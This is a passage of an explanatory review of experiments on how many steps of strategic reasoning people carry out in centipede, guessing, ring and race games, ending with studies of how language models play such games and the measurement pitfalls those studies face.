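| Always defects | Every order | Every order |

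The same act of cooperation in the second repetition can thus point to three different limits, depending on what happened in the first.

An experimenter can learn more by asking players for complete plans, a technique known as the strategy method, than by watching one play of the game, which shows player 1's response to only one of player 2's possible first moves. If player 1 plans to cooperate in the second repetition whatever player 2 does in the first, she cannot both be rational and strongly believe that player 2 is rational. At least one of his possible first moves must be compatible with his being rational. After that move, she has to expect him to defect in the third repetition regardless of what she does, so cooperating in the second lowers her payoff by 1 and brings no later gain. The method assumes that people plan for hypothetical situations as they would act in real ones.

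### First and second movers in the centipede game

A common interpretation of centipede experiments is that subjects who continue longer reason less deeply. Brandenburger and colleagues prove that this is true of player 1, who moves first, but not of player 2.

For player 1, the maximum across all settings equals the one that extensive-form rationalizability assigns. The table applies their result to the earlier six-move game and to a five-move version in which player 1 moves last. If nobody stops in the five-move version, the payoffs are 4 and 6.

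| Player 1's plan | Maximum in the six-move game | Maximum in the five-move game |
|---|---|---|
| Never stops | Rational only | Not rational |
| Stops at move 5 | Second order | First order |
| Stops at move 3 | Fourth order | Third order |
| Stops at move 1 | Every order | Every order |

For instance, a player 1 who plans to stop at move 5 of the six-move game hopes that player 2 will wait until move 6. Player 2 would wait that long if he expected player 1 never to stop, and player 1 would never stop if she expected player 2 to continue at move 6. But no rational player 2 continues at move 6, so this chain of reasons supports a second-order belief but not one of a higher order.

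A single centipede game cannot separate every order of reasoning from the next. In the six-move version, first-order and second-order reasoners may both stop at move 5. The five-move version can separate them, because a first-order reasoner may still stop at move 5 but a second-order reasoner has to stop earlier. In their earlier working paper, Brandenburger and colleagues therefore suggest having a subject play a series of centipede games as the first mover, which lets a researcher separate any order from the next.

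We can infer almost nothing from player 2's moves about his order of strong belief. Suppose every rational player 1 would stop at once because she expects player 2 to stop at move 2. If she continues, player 2 no longer has to think her rational. He may believe that she will never stop, and then his best plan is to stop at move 6. All his plans except continuing at move 6 are compatible with strong belief of every order. In the five-move version, where he never faces the last decision, all his plans are.

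Player 1 cannot justify her first move in this way, because nobody has surprised her yet. Suppose both players had strong beliefs of every order and she still continued. Take the longest play that their possible plans allow. It ends when one player stops, and nothing before that contradicts either player's rationality. The player who moved just before must therefore have expected the opponent to stop next, and would have done better by stopping first. The argument resembles Aumann's proof for the centipede game, but relies on strong belief instead of knowledge.

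### What an observer may infer

As in simultaneous games, moves in a sequential game can at best reveal a maximum order of belief. But the observer can no longer find that maximum by counting the rounds of a single elimination, and has to work it out separately for each game and each player's role. Moves that a player makes before anything surprising has happened are not always informative. They are in the centipede game and the Prisoner's Dilemma, but leaving the Battle of the Sexes is also a first move and is compatible with every order of belief.

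Further assumptions allow stronger conclusions. If the players rule out no beliefs, the count from extensive-form rationalizability is correct, and a player who leaves the Battle of the Sexes has at most a first-order strong belief. This assumption would be easier to defend for strangers in an unfamiliar game than for people who share a history or know each other's reputations. An observer who knows the relevant reputation or convention can include it in the analysis, but a mistake about it can change the estimated order of strong belief from one to infinity.

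Researchers using level-k models get sharper estimates by assuming how a level-0 player behaves, which fixes what a level-1 player believes. Researchers can also measure beliefs instead of assuming them. Brandenburger and colleagues cite work by Marciano Siniscalchi, who tries to elicit what players believe about strategies at different points in a game, and by Paul Healy, who also asks about beliefs in rationality. Such data could show whether a second mover who continues in the centipede game thinks the first mover acted irrationally, or whether the second mover hasn't thought about the first mover's reasons at all.

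Even a correctly identified maximum is a limit on what a player believes about others, not necessarily on her ability to reason. She may have met opponents whose moves she could not explain, and so expect the next one to be irrational too. If she thinks he will continue at move 6 of the centipede game, her best plan is never to stop, even if she could carry out all six rounds of elimination herself.

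## How many rounds people carry out, 1992 to 2026

In simultaneous games, most people at first act as if they had carried out two to four rounds of elimination, and more with practice. Results from sequential games are less consistent. A player who departs from backward induction may not have looked far enough ahead, may doubt that the opponent will reason well, or may care about the opponent's payoff. Some experiments remove one or two of these causes to find out how much the others matter.

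### Guessing games and level-k estimates

Rosemarie Nagel published the first laboratory study of the guessing game in 1995. Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. Two-thirds of the average cannot exceed 66.7, so naming 66.7 weakly dominates naming anything higher, and the first round deletes the higher numbers. By the same argument, the second round deletes everything above 44.4, the third deletes everything above 29.6, and so on towards 0.

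First guesses in Nagel's experiment averaged about 37, and many were close to 33 or 22. A level-k model accounts for the guesses near 33 and 22. If level-0 players guess at random, their average is 50, so a level-1 player guesses 33 and a level-2 player guesses 22. A guess of 33 survives two rounds of elimination and a guess of 22 survives three.

Newspaper and magazine readers carried out somewhat more rounds. ChessBase's *6000 chess players took part in our beauty contest* gives the winning targets of two public contests, 12.61 in the *Financial Times* in 1997 and 14.72 in *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* in 1998, so the average guesses were about 19 and 22. A reader who carried out every round and guessed 0 would have lost both contests, because the best guess depends on how many rounds everyone else carries out.

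Level-k estimates also depend on the rule assumed for level 0. A player who guesses 22 is at level 2 if she thinks level-0 players average 50, but at level 1 if she thinks they favour 33.

### Ring games

Terri Kneeland's ring games, published in 2015, measure orders of belief without such a rule. Four players form a ring, and each player's payoff depends on her own choice and the next player's. Player 4, whose payoff depends on player 1's choice, has a strictly dominant strategy.

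In a simplified version, everyone chooses a or b, and players 1, 2 and 3 each want to match the next player. The experimenter uses two such games that differ only in player 4's payoffs. Player 4's dominant choice is a in one game and b in the other. Each subject plays all four positions in both games.

A rational subject switches from a to b as player 4. If she also believes that others are rational, she switches as player 3 too, because she expects player 4 to switch. Switching as player 2 requires a second-order belief in rationality, and switching as player 1 requires a third-order belief.

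Player 3's payoffs are the same in both games, so a subject who ignores player 4's incentives has no reason to change her action between them when she plays as player 3, whatever she thinks an unsophisticated player would do. Kneeland had to assume only that subjects do not react to changes in payoffs that their reasoning does not take into account.

| What the choices are consistent with | Rounds survived | Share of subjects |
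|---|---|---|
| Rationality | At least 1 | 93% |
| Rationality and first-order belief in it | At least 2 | 71% |
| Rationality and second-order belief in it | At least 3 | 44% |
| Rationality and third-order belief in it | 4 | 22% |

So the median subject completed two rounds. Because the game has four players, the experiment cannot distinguish people who would stop at four rounds from those who would go further.

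### The same task by elimination and by backward induction

In *Implementation by Iterative Dominance and Backward Induction* (2002), Katok, Sefton and Yavas compared the two methods in a game with longer chains of reasoning. Two players get 100 points each if both choose a, 200 each if both choose b, and nothing if their choices differ. They divided this game into ten stages, each worth a tenth of these payoffs, and added a 50-point fine designed to make both players choose a in every stage.

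In Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima's simultaneous version, each player submits a sequence of ten choices. The player whose first b comes earlier pays the fine, and both pay if their first b's come at the same stage. In Jacob Glazer and Motty Perry's sequential version, the players take turns, and whoever chooses b last pays.

Starting with b is strictly dominated in the simultaneous version. If the opponent also starts with b, for example, a player who switched her first choice to a would lose 20 points from that stage but avoid the fine of 50. After the first round deletes all sequences that start with b, the same argument applies to the second stage. Ten rounds leave only the sequence of ten a's. In the sequential version, backward induction starts from the last stage and takes twenty steps, one for each move.

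The 174 subjects, all business students, each played one version 17 times against changing opponents. The first three games were for practice.

| | Simultaneous version | Sequential version |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted outcome in the first paid game | 0 of 43 pairs | 3 of 44 pairs |
| Predicted outcome in all paid games | 15% | 10% |
| Predicted outcome in the last game | 30% | 18% |
| Players who avoided an obviously dominated choice | 95% | 98% (second movers) |

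Nearly everyone took the first step, but few pairs reached the end. About nine in ten sequences had the pattern that a limited number of steps would produce, with a's before b's in the simultaneous version and b's before a's in the sequential version. These sequences averaged three or four a's in the early games and were mostly a's by the last game.

In the simultaneous version, a sequence that starts with three or four a's survives three or four rounds. In the sequential version, three or four final a's correspond to five to eight steps of backward induction, because the players alternate. Even so, the sequential version led to the predicted outcome slightly less often. Most of the differences between the two versions were not statistically significant, but they do not support the idea that people find the sequential version easier.

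Subjects in other experiments with simultaneous games showed similar limits. Katok and colleagues report that subjects in an earlier study by Sefton and Yavas also usually completed three or four rounds. They add that Costa-Gomes and colleagues found high compliance with equilibrium in payoff tables that take one or two rounds to solve, but much lower compliance in those that take three.

Players who chose b in Katok and colleagues' experiment had not necessarily stopped reasoning. Some may have hoped that their opponents would also try for the higher joint payoff. In the simultaneous version, two players who both submitted ten b's would each earn 150 points after the fine, compared with 100 each for ten a's. The share of games with the predicted outcome also varied across the five simultaneous sessions, from 0 to 37%.

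### Why people pass in the centipede game

Players in the centipede game can earn much more together if they ignore backward induction. McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, had pairs of subjects play it for money. According to Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, only about 5% of McKelvey and Palfrey's subjects stopped at the first move. A later replication, *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015), found that subjects moved somewhat faster towards the backward-induction outcome over repeated play.

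McKelvey and Palfrey suggest that subjects see a small chance of facing an altruist, who would pass (let the game continue) even when stopping would earn him more. This gives a selfish player a reason to pass early on too, because her opponent may be an altruist or may think she is one. As the payoffs grow, selfish players become more likely to stop.

The payoffs that later researchers used with chess players show how little doubt is enough.

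| Move | Who moves | Payoffs in dollars if that player stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | 4, 1 |
| 2 | Player 2 | 2, 8 |
| 3 | Player 1 | 16, 4 |
| 4 | Player 2 | 8, 32 |
| 5 | Player 1 | 64, 16 |
| 6 | Player 2 | 32, 128 |
| Nobody stops | | 256, 64 |

At move 1, player 1 gets $4 by stopping. If she passes and player 2 stops, she gets $2, but if he also passes, she can secure $16 by stopping at move 3. Passing is better on average if she thinks the probability that he will pass is above one in seven. The same threshold applies at every move except the last.

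### Two experiments with chess players

To find people who would not have such doubts, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field Centipedes*, recruited highly ranked chess players at tournaments. The first player stopped at once in 69% of the chess players' games, whereas only 7.5% of students stopped at the first move. All 26 Grandmasters who moved first stopped at once, as did 22 of the 29 International Masters, the next rank down, according to *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* (2020), a teaching notebook based on the data.

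Levitt, List and Sadoff followed this design as closely as they could at two American tournaments, and got nearly the opposite result.

| | Palacios-Huerta and Volij | Levitt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 211 | 102 |
| First player stopped at once | 69% | 3.9% |
| Grandmasters who moved first and stopped | 26 of 26 | 0 of 16 |

Palacios-Huerta and Volij think chess players stop because they reason backwards by habit and expect other chess players to do the same. Their laboratory sessions support the part about expectations, because chess players stopped at the first move less often against students than against one another, although their ability was the same in both cases. When students faced chess players, games ended in the backward-induction outcome ten times as often as when students faced students.

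Levitt and colleagues point out that cooperation is common in tournament chess, where players sometimes agree on a draw or on how to share the prize money before a game. One Grandmaster in their experiment explained that he passed because he could trust his opponent, who was his friend. First movers also earned more by passing at move 1, an average of $44.85 compared with $4 for stopping.

Of the players who reached the last move, 37% passed, which cost them $64 and gave the opponent another $224. Neither limited lookahead nor doubt about the opponent explains this choice, because no move follows it. Concern for the opponent's payoff is the most natural explanation, though some players may have misunderstood the game.

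The conflict between the two experiments remains unexplained. Levitt and colleagues also had each pair play two other games, but these do not seem to explain the difference, because the players did not know about them in advance and only 1.9% of the pairs that began with the centipede game stopped at the first move. Chess skill alone cannot explain the result in *Field Centipedes*, since players of similar rank in the later experiment hardly ever stopped at the first move.

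### Races with a winning strategy

The other two games were races to 100, which test lookahead more directly. Players take turns adding a number to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins $10. In one race they can add any number from 1 to 9, and player 2 can always win by bringing the total to 10, 20, 30 and so on. In the other they can add any number from 1 to 10, and player 1 can always win by starting with 1 and then bringing the total to 12, 23, 34 and so on.

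Only one player in a race gets the money, so the players have no joint gain from cooperating. Because a race has two outcomes and the players' interests are strictly opposed, one round of elimination solves it, and a player with a winning strategy does not need to believe that her opponent is rational. But to find the winning first step by looking ahead, she has to work through 18 further moves.

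In 57% of the games in the first race, one of the chess players found the solution, bringing the total to 10 and making no mistakes afterwards. In the second race, players solved only 13% of the games at the first opportunity, and nearly two-thirds remained unsolved until the total reached 78 or more. Levitt and colleagues suggest that multiples of ten are an easier pattern to notice than 67, 78 and 89.

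The last few moves show how far ahead players looked when they had not found the pattern. About three-quarters of those who could still solve the second race at 89 did so, which requires looking two moves beyond one's own. Only about a fifth solved it at 78, which requires looking four moves beyond.

Strong chess players may not have an advantage in such unfamiliar games. ChessBase cites psychological research showing that excellent players do not calculate much deeper than amateurs. They recognise more patterns from earlier chess games, which lets them focus on the relevant moves. In the first race, half of the Grandmasters solved the game at their first opportunity, compared with 39% of all players, but those who missed it did poorly afterwards.

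Success in the races did not predict stopping in the centipede game. Of the fifteen players who made no mistakes in either race, ten moved first in the centipede game, and all ten passed. The players who solved neither race before its last step passed at similarly high rates. We therefore cannot tell from a pass whether a player can reason backwards.

Shorter races can be hard too. Levitt and colleagues report that 14% of subjects in an experiment by Dufwenberg, Sundaram and Butler solved a six-step race on the first move of their first game. In a four-step race that Gneezy, Rustichini and Vostroknutov studied, 46.5% of players made no error on the first move during the first five games. With experience, these players switched from reasoning forwards to reasoning backwards.

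The problem persists even when the prizes are large. In *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction*, Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues (2022) studied more than 40 years of the American game show *The Price Is Right*. In one part of the show, three contestants take turns to spin a wheel once or twice, and the highest total that does not exceed a dollar wins. The first contestant has to consider both of the others to play optimally, but many chose as if they had to beat only the next one.

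### Computer opponents and training

The bargaining experiment in Johnson, Camerer and colleagues' *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* (2002) allows a rough estimate of how much each cause matters. Two people had up to three rounds to agree on how to divide a sum of money, which was $5 in the first round, $2.50 in the second and $1.25 in the third. Player 1 made the first and third offers, and player 2 made the second.

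If the players care only about money, player 1 could keep almost all of the $1.25 in the third round. Player 2 would therefore have to offer her $1.25 in the second round, leaving himself $1.25. Player 1 can foresee this, so she offers him $1.25 in the first round and keeps $3.75.

The subjects offered $2.11 on average. When they knew they were playing against computers that would follow backward induction, they offered $1.84. After Johnson and colleagues taught them backward induction, they offered the computers $1.22.

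Replacing human opponents with computers lowered the average offer by 27 cents. The change removed both concern for the opponent's payoff and doubt about the opponent's reasoning, so the experiment does not separate their effects. Instruction lowered the average offer by a further 62 cents, which suggests that limited lookahead was the largest cause of the high offers.

The researchers also hid the amounts available in each round and recorded which ones the subjects looked at. Untrained subjects did not look at the later amounts in the order, or for the length of time, that backward induction requires. Generosity after a correct calculation therefore cannot alone explain their offers.

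When trained subjects bargained with untrained people, their offers rose from $1.25 to about halfway between that and $2.11. A trained player may lose money if the opponent rejects a low offer, so people who can reason backwards still have to allow for those who do not.

The different designs leave different explanations for shallow play.

| Design | Causes it removes | Causes that remain |
|---|---|---|
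| Centipede game between people | None | All three |
| Race with a winning strategy | Doubt about the opponent, concern for the other's payoff | Limited lookahead |
| Computer opponent known to be fully rational | Doubt about the opponent, concern for the other's payoff | Limited lookahead |
| The same opponent after successful training | All three | None |
| Recorded choices of earlier human players | Concern for the other's payoff | Limited lookahead, doubt about the opponent |
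| Last move of the centipede game | Limited lookahead, doubt about the opponent | Concern for the other's payoff |

Comparing how subjects play against a rational computer with how they play against recorded human choices isolates the effect of their doubts about the opponent. Nobody else gains or loses money in either case, so any difference in play should come from what subjects expect the opponent to do.

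### Whether a person's depth is stable

The number of rounds a person carries out in one game is a poor predictor of the number she will carry out in another. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015) found limited consistency between two families of games. Cerigioni and colleagues (2019) found a correlation of only 0.10 between the levels the same people reached in ring games and in guessing games.

People may be equally able in two games but have different expectations of their opponents. To test this, experimenters had subjects play ring games and two-player guessing games against computers, and told them that the computers were fully rational. More subjects chose equilibrium strategies than when they faced recorded human choices. About 38% showed the same order of rationality in both kinds of game, more than chance would explain. Subjects at the lowest and highest orders were fairly consistent,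 while those in between often showed different orders in the two kinds of game.

Doubt about other players therefore makes some people stop before they reach their limit, but it doesn't explain every early stop. Ye Jin (2021) used a sequential version of the ring games and estimated that about half of the subjects who stopped at the second or third order had reached the limit of their ability. The rest could have gone further if they had expected deeper reasoning from the other players.

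Some people may also think their opponents reason more deeply than they themselves do. Level-k models rule this out, because every player in them believes that the others are at lower levels. Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2022), in *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?*, designed two games to detect such beliefs. In the first, the opponent has a dominant strategy, so a subject can predict his choice if she believes he is rational. To predict his choice in the second, she needs a more specific idea of how he reasons.

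Given the payoffs, a subject who believes that her opponent is rational and reasons as the level-k model assumes should value the second game more. A subject who believes that her opponent is rational but cannot work out what the opponent will do may prefer the first. Subjects were asked to choose an action in each game and then state how much playing that game was worth to them.

About half of the choices were inconsistent with the model, as were 64% of those made by subjects who believed that their opponent was rational. Many people therefore do not reason as level-k models assume, but the results don't establish exactly what they believe instead. One possibility is that they think their opponent is smarter.

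Subjects faced both an economics PhD student and an undergraduate, and 72% reasoned the same way about both. About 12% fitted the level-k model only against the undergraduate, as we would expect if they thought the PhD student was more sophisticated than they were. But 16% fitted it only against the PhD student.

### Models of depth in game trees

Level-k models were developed for games in which players choose once. In a sequential game, players can learn about an opponent's level from his moves. Lin and Palfrey (2024) built a model in which players start with beliefs about how common each lower level is and revise them as the game proceeds.

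Suppose that a level-0 player in the centipede game stops or passes at random at every move. Such a player will probably stop early, so an opponent who has passed several times is more likely to be following a plan, and therefore to stop soon. This gives the other player a reason to stop first. In centipede games where the total payoff grows by a constant amount, Lin and Palfrey's model predicts earlier stopping than a model in which the players choose complete plans from a payoff table.

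Subjects may also pass because they are experimenting with different strategies or press the wrong key, according to the online handbook EconPort. García-Pola, Iriberri and Kovářík compared such explanations in *Non-equilibrium Play in Centipede Games* (2020). They asked subjects for complete plans in many centipede games with different payoffs, because competing explanations often predict the same behaviour in the standard version. No single model accounted for everyone who departed from backward induction. Level-k reasoning explained many of the choices, and so did a model in which players make errors, but less often when the errors cost them more.

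Even a complete plan may not reveal a player's level. In *Identifying Level-k Reasoning in Repeated Games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) studied 394 students who played 25 repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. After each repetition, there was a 75% chance of another, so the students had no known last repetition to reason backwards from. For each repeated game, they chose one of ten strategies, such as always defecting or copying the opponent's last move. In the first and last games, they also estimated how often others chose each strategy.

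Gill and Rosokha used students' choices and beliefs to classify a substantial share of them as level 1 or level 2. They needed both because a student who always defects may be at either level. She is at level 1 if she thinks that others choose among the ten strategies at random, and at level 2 if she expects others to always defect. Students who scored higher on a test of logical reasoning were more likely to be at level 2.

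Students also moved from level 1 to level 2 as they gained experience. In an earlier version of the paper, Gill and Rosokha report that 187 students initially thought others chose almost at random, but 113 still thought so in the last game.

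## How many steps language models carry out, 2023 to 2026

Researchers usually measure how deeply large language models reason about opponents with the simultaneous games that economists use to study people. The better language models of 2024 and 2025 mostly played at levels 2 to 4 of a level-k model, although several could reach higher levels when the experimenter told them how the opponent reasoned. The strongest language models of 2026 rarely make mistakes in unfamiliar card games with several moves, but researchers measured their play in chips won and lost rather than steps of reasoning.

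### What the scores measure

Most studies use the guessing game, in which players try to guess two-thirds, or some other multiple p, of the average guess. Researchers ask a model the same question many times in separate conversations and treat each answer as one subject's guess. If level-0 players average 50, a level-k player guesses 50 × pᵏ. Researchers then estimate the mixture of levels that best fits the answers.

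Some researchers instead fit a cognitive hierarchy model, in which each player expects the others to be a mixture of all lower levels. Its parameter τ is the average number of steps players take. If τ is 1.5, a player who takes two steps expects 40% of the others to take no steps and 60% to take one. She therefore expects an average of 40 and names 27, whereas a level-2 player names 22.

The 11-20 money request game, which Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein published in 2012, makes the levels easier to identify. Two players each ask for a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for one less than the other receives 20 more. Asking for 20 is the obvious starting point, 19 is the best reply to 20, 18 is the best reply to 19, and so on.

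A level in these games is not a number of elimination rounds.

| Game | Choices at levels 0, 1 and 2 | Rounds that solve it |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing game, many players, p = 2/3 | 50, 33, 22 | No finite number |
| Guessing game, two players, p = 2/3 | 50, 33, 22 | 1 |
| Guessing game, many players, p = 4/3 | 50, 67, 89 | Elimination deletes nothing |
| 11-20 game | 20, 19, 18 | Elimination deletes nothing |

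One round of elimination solves the two-player guessing game. Two-thirds of the average of two numbers is always closer to the lower one, so the lower number wins and 0 weakly dominates every other guess. When the target is four-thirds of the average, every number is the only one that earns a share of the prize against some set of guesses by the others, so no number is dominated. No number is dominated in the 11-20 game either, because each number from 11 to 19 is the only best reply to the number above it, and 20 is the only best reply to 11. A level-3 player in that game therefore follows three best replies in a row without eliminating any strategy.

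In quantal response models, the parameter λ measures how reliably a player picks the better option. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(λU), where U is its expected payoff. If one of two options pays 1 more than the other, the player picks it 50% of the time when λ is 0, 73% when λ is 1 and 95% when λ is 3. Writing the same payoffs in cents instead of dollars would divide λ by 100, so estimates from games with different stakes are not comparable. A high λ does not imply deep reasoning, because a player can reliably choose the best reply to a very naive belief about the other players.

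Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, note that λ also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Their estimates of λ in a bluffing game ranged from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini. But a fixed bluffing rate for each model predicted new choices at least as well, so the estimates are poor evidence that the models weighed the payoffs at all.

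Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, combined both approaches in a truncated quantal response model. Players' levels average τ, and a level-k player has λ = γk, so higher-level players also make fewer errors. γ is meant to account for differences between games. But in a symmetric game with two options, the data consist of a single frequency, which many combinations of τ and γ fit equally well.

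Jia and colleagues tested 22 models from 2024 and early 2025 on 13 games, 30 times each. OpenAI's o1 scored 4.74 in one zero-sum game but only 0.14 in a game that mixed common and opposed interests. Games of the mixed kind include the Prisoner's Dilemma, where one round of eliminating strictly dominated strategies leaves only defection, so a low score there may reflect a preference for cooperating. In one game with private information, six models received exactly the same score of 4.225. That appears to be the highest score the fit can give a model that always chooses the best answer, so it doesn't show that the models carried out four steps.

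### Reasoning models in the guessing game

Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, compared three standard models with three reasoning models, trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. Newer models have since replaced all six. The table gives Kader and Lee's estimates of τ for these models, along with estimates they made in the same way from earlier experiments with people.

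| | 11 players, p = 2/3 | 2 players, p = 2/3 | 11 players, p = 4/3 | Individual ranges and multiples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4** | 2.39 | 0.87 | 0.00 | Not tested |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 2.87 | 1.17 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| **Gemini 1.5 Flash** | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Not tested |
| **o1-preview (reasoning)** | 4.42 | 7.09 | 0.95 | 2.84 |
| **Claude 4 Sonnet (reasoning)** | 4.00 | 2.33 | 0.00 | 1.94 |
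| **Gemini 2.0 Flash (reasoning)** | 2.46 | 1.86 | 0.00 | 1.51 |
| **People** | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 1.78 |

The reasoning models did better than the standard ones in most of these games, and o1-preview did best in all of them. In the two-player game, a player who notices that the lower number always wins can name 0 after one step, without any belief about the opponent, so o1-preview's score of 7.09 does not mean that it took seven steps. The score of 0.00 for people in the first column is also hard to take literally, because many of the guesses in Nagel's experiment fit levels 1 and 2.

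For the last column, Kader and Lee used 16 games in which each player has her own range of numbers and aims for her own multiple of the other player's number. In their example, player 1 picks a number from 100 to 900 and wants it to be half of player 2's, while player 2 picks from 100 to 500 and wants one and a half times player 1's. Half of player 2's number is at most 250, so the first round deletes player 1's numbers above 250. The highest number worth choosing then falls to 375 for player 2, and after that to 187.5 for player 1. After ten rounds, only 100 is left for player 1 and only 150 for player 2.

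These games are a better test than the standard guessing game because the solution is harder to guess and appears less often in textbooks. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 failed nearly all of the practice questions about best replies, so Kader and Lee excluded both models. The estimate for o1-preview was about one step higher than the estimate for people, but the confidence intervals overlap widely.

The models ranked differently in the 11-20 game. People mostly chose at levels 2 and 3, and of the six models, only Gemini 2.0 Flash matched them. o1-preview and Claude 4 Sonnet often asked for 20 or seemed to choose at random. Asking for 19 is better than asking for 20 if the opponent has more than a 5% chance of asking for 20, so a model that chose 20 may have overlooked this or expected the opponent to go lower. Like people, models can show very different depths in different games.

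### Being able to reason deeply and choosing to

A guess well above 0 in the guessing game with p = 2/3 may mean that a model could not reason further, or that it expected its opponent to stop reasoning early. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, separated these explanations by first telling each model its opponent's level of reasoning and checking whether it chose the best reply. They tested eight models, including OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1.

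Most of the models could find the best reply to opponents at fairly deep levels. Their errors in the guessing game came mainly from arithmetic, and many answers that missed the correct number by more than 5% were within 10% of it. The amount of text a model produced did not predict its accuracy.

When the researchers did not specify the opponent's level, the models usually stopped at level 3 or 4. Claude 3.7 with extended thinking first worked out a lower guess and then returned to a higher one in 37% of its runs, and o3 did so in 21%. The level at which the models stopped also changed with the description of the opponent.

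| Model | "Opponent" | Human | Language model | Expert | Itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **o3** | Level 2 | Level 2 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| **Claude 3.7 (thinking)** | Level 3 | Level 2 | Level 4 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| **DeepSeek R1** | Level 2 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |

All three models most often stopped at level 2 against a human and guessed 0, the equilibrium, against an expert or a copy of themselves. Stopping early against people is sensible, since a guess of 0 would have lost the newspaper contests of the 1990s. An experimenter who doesn't describe the opponent therefore measures a model's prediction of the opponent's play at least as much as its ability to carry out more steps. The models' written reasoning also supports this interpretation, but it is weaker evidence than the guesses because a model's explanation may not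 match the process that produced its answer.

Choosing how many steps of reasoning to carry out can be harder than carrying them out. *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) reports tournaments held in late 2025 in which each entrant divided 100 campaign trips among nine states. Whoever made more trips to a state won it, and every entry played every other entry. People took all of the top ten places in both tournaments that included language models, even when the models submitted as many entries as the people did. Deeper reasoning helped only at the level that suited these opponents, and reasoning beyond that level brought no clear advantage.

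The tournament tested one-time allocations against a large, mixed group, not the longest chain of reasoning a model could follow. The researchers recruited the human volunteers through their own YouTube and social media channels, so the volunteers may have been better at such games than most people.

### Familiar games, wording and cut-off answers

Language models are trained on many discussions of the guessing game, so a model can repeat the equilibrium answer, 0, and appear to have reasoned through many steps when it hasn't. Kader and Lee suspect that this explains the drop when p is 4/3, because most published discussions cover versions in which the guesses go down. That is plausible, but people also scored only 0.36 in that version, so there may be another explanation. The benchmark is also less clear than usual, because this version has an equilibrium at 0 as well as the one at 100,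 which Kader and Lee take to be the only one. If everyone names 0, a player who alone raises her guess moves farther from the target than the rest.

When groups of 11 copies of the same model played ten times and saw the results, every model except Gemini 1.5 came close to 0 with p = 2/3 and close to 100 with p = 4/3. Most models had shown no depth of reasoning on their first attempt at the unfamiliar p = 4/3 version, but they could adjust to it with feedback.

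Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli addressed the possibility that models had memorised solutions by writing a payoff table with six unnamed actions per player and no story. The models could still find best replies at set depths, which a memorised textbook solution cannot explain. However, the instructions asked them to work through the levels one by one, so this is evidence of what they could do when prompted.

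A simpler check is to change the numbers in a known game. In *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners*, Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025) had Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet play the two-player guessing game with a range of 100 to 200 instead of 0 to 100. Sonnet, the more capable model, gave valid guesses less often than Haiku. This may be because Sonnet relied more on the textbook version, whose usual answers of 33 and 22 fall outside the new range.

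Trencsenyi and colleagues also subtracted 100 from the new guesses and compared them with the old ones, but a difference there is harder to interpret because a model that reasoned equally well in both games would still produce different distributions. A level-1 player who expects 150 names 100, which becomes 0 after the subtraction, whereas a level-1 player in the original game names 33.

In the same study, the prompt's wording strongly affected even the first round of elimination. With a plain prompt and the original range, 2 of 100 Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs named 0, the dominant choice. When the prompt first asked the model what kind of situation this was, what kind of person it was and what such a person should do, 52 of 100 did. Among people, about 12% of students and 38% of experts chose 0. Neither of the model's results alone establishes whether it could recognise a dominant strategy.

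Telling a model to reason step by step doesn't reliably help. In Jia and colleagues' sequential games, this instruction raised GPT-4o's score from 0.22 to 1.60 but lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's from 1.68 to 0.21. Across all games, it tended to raise weaker scores but often didn't raise stronger ones.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that wording affects some models far more than others. In their bluffing game, each player privately sees a number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one, and the opponent may challenge the claim. The researchers described the same incentives in three ways. GPT-4o-mini bluffed with low numbers 8% of the time under the original description and about two-thirds of the time under the other two. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed 58% to 59% of the time under all three. Only the original description used the word "bluff", which may partly explain the difference.

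The most serious problem in that study came from the software. The researchers limited every answer to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), and some reasoning models reached the limit before giving a visible answer. The software then recorded a fixed move instead. This happened in 1,274 of the 1,280 moves by Moonshot's model Kimi K2 in the bluffing game. The software recorded an empty answer as defection in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and as the equilibrium bid in an auction, so a model that hadn't answered in the auction appeared to play perfectly.

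Pechon-Elkins and Chun found these errors by checking the raw transcripts from February 2026, and withdrew their first profile of Kimi K2 and several comparisons between models. Any study that doesn't report how many answers were empty or incomplete could contain the same errors. Reasoning models are the most likely to be affected because they write the most before answering.

### Games in which players take turns

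Most of the scores so far come from games in which all players choose once, at the same time, so the games involve no lookahead. None of these studies reports how many steps of backward induction a model completes in a centipede game, in alternating-offers bargaining or in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a known end.

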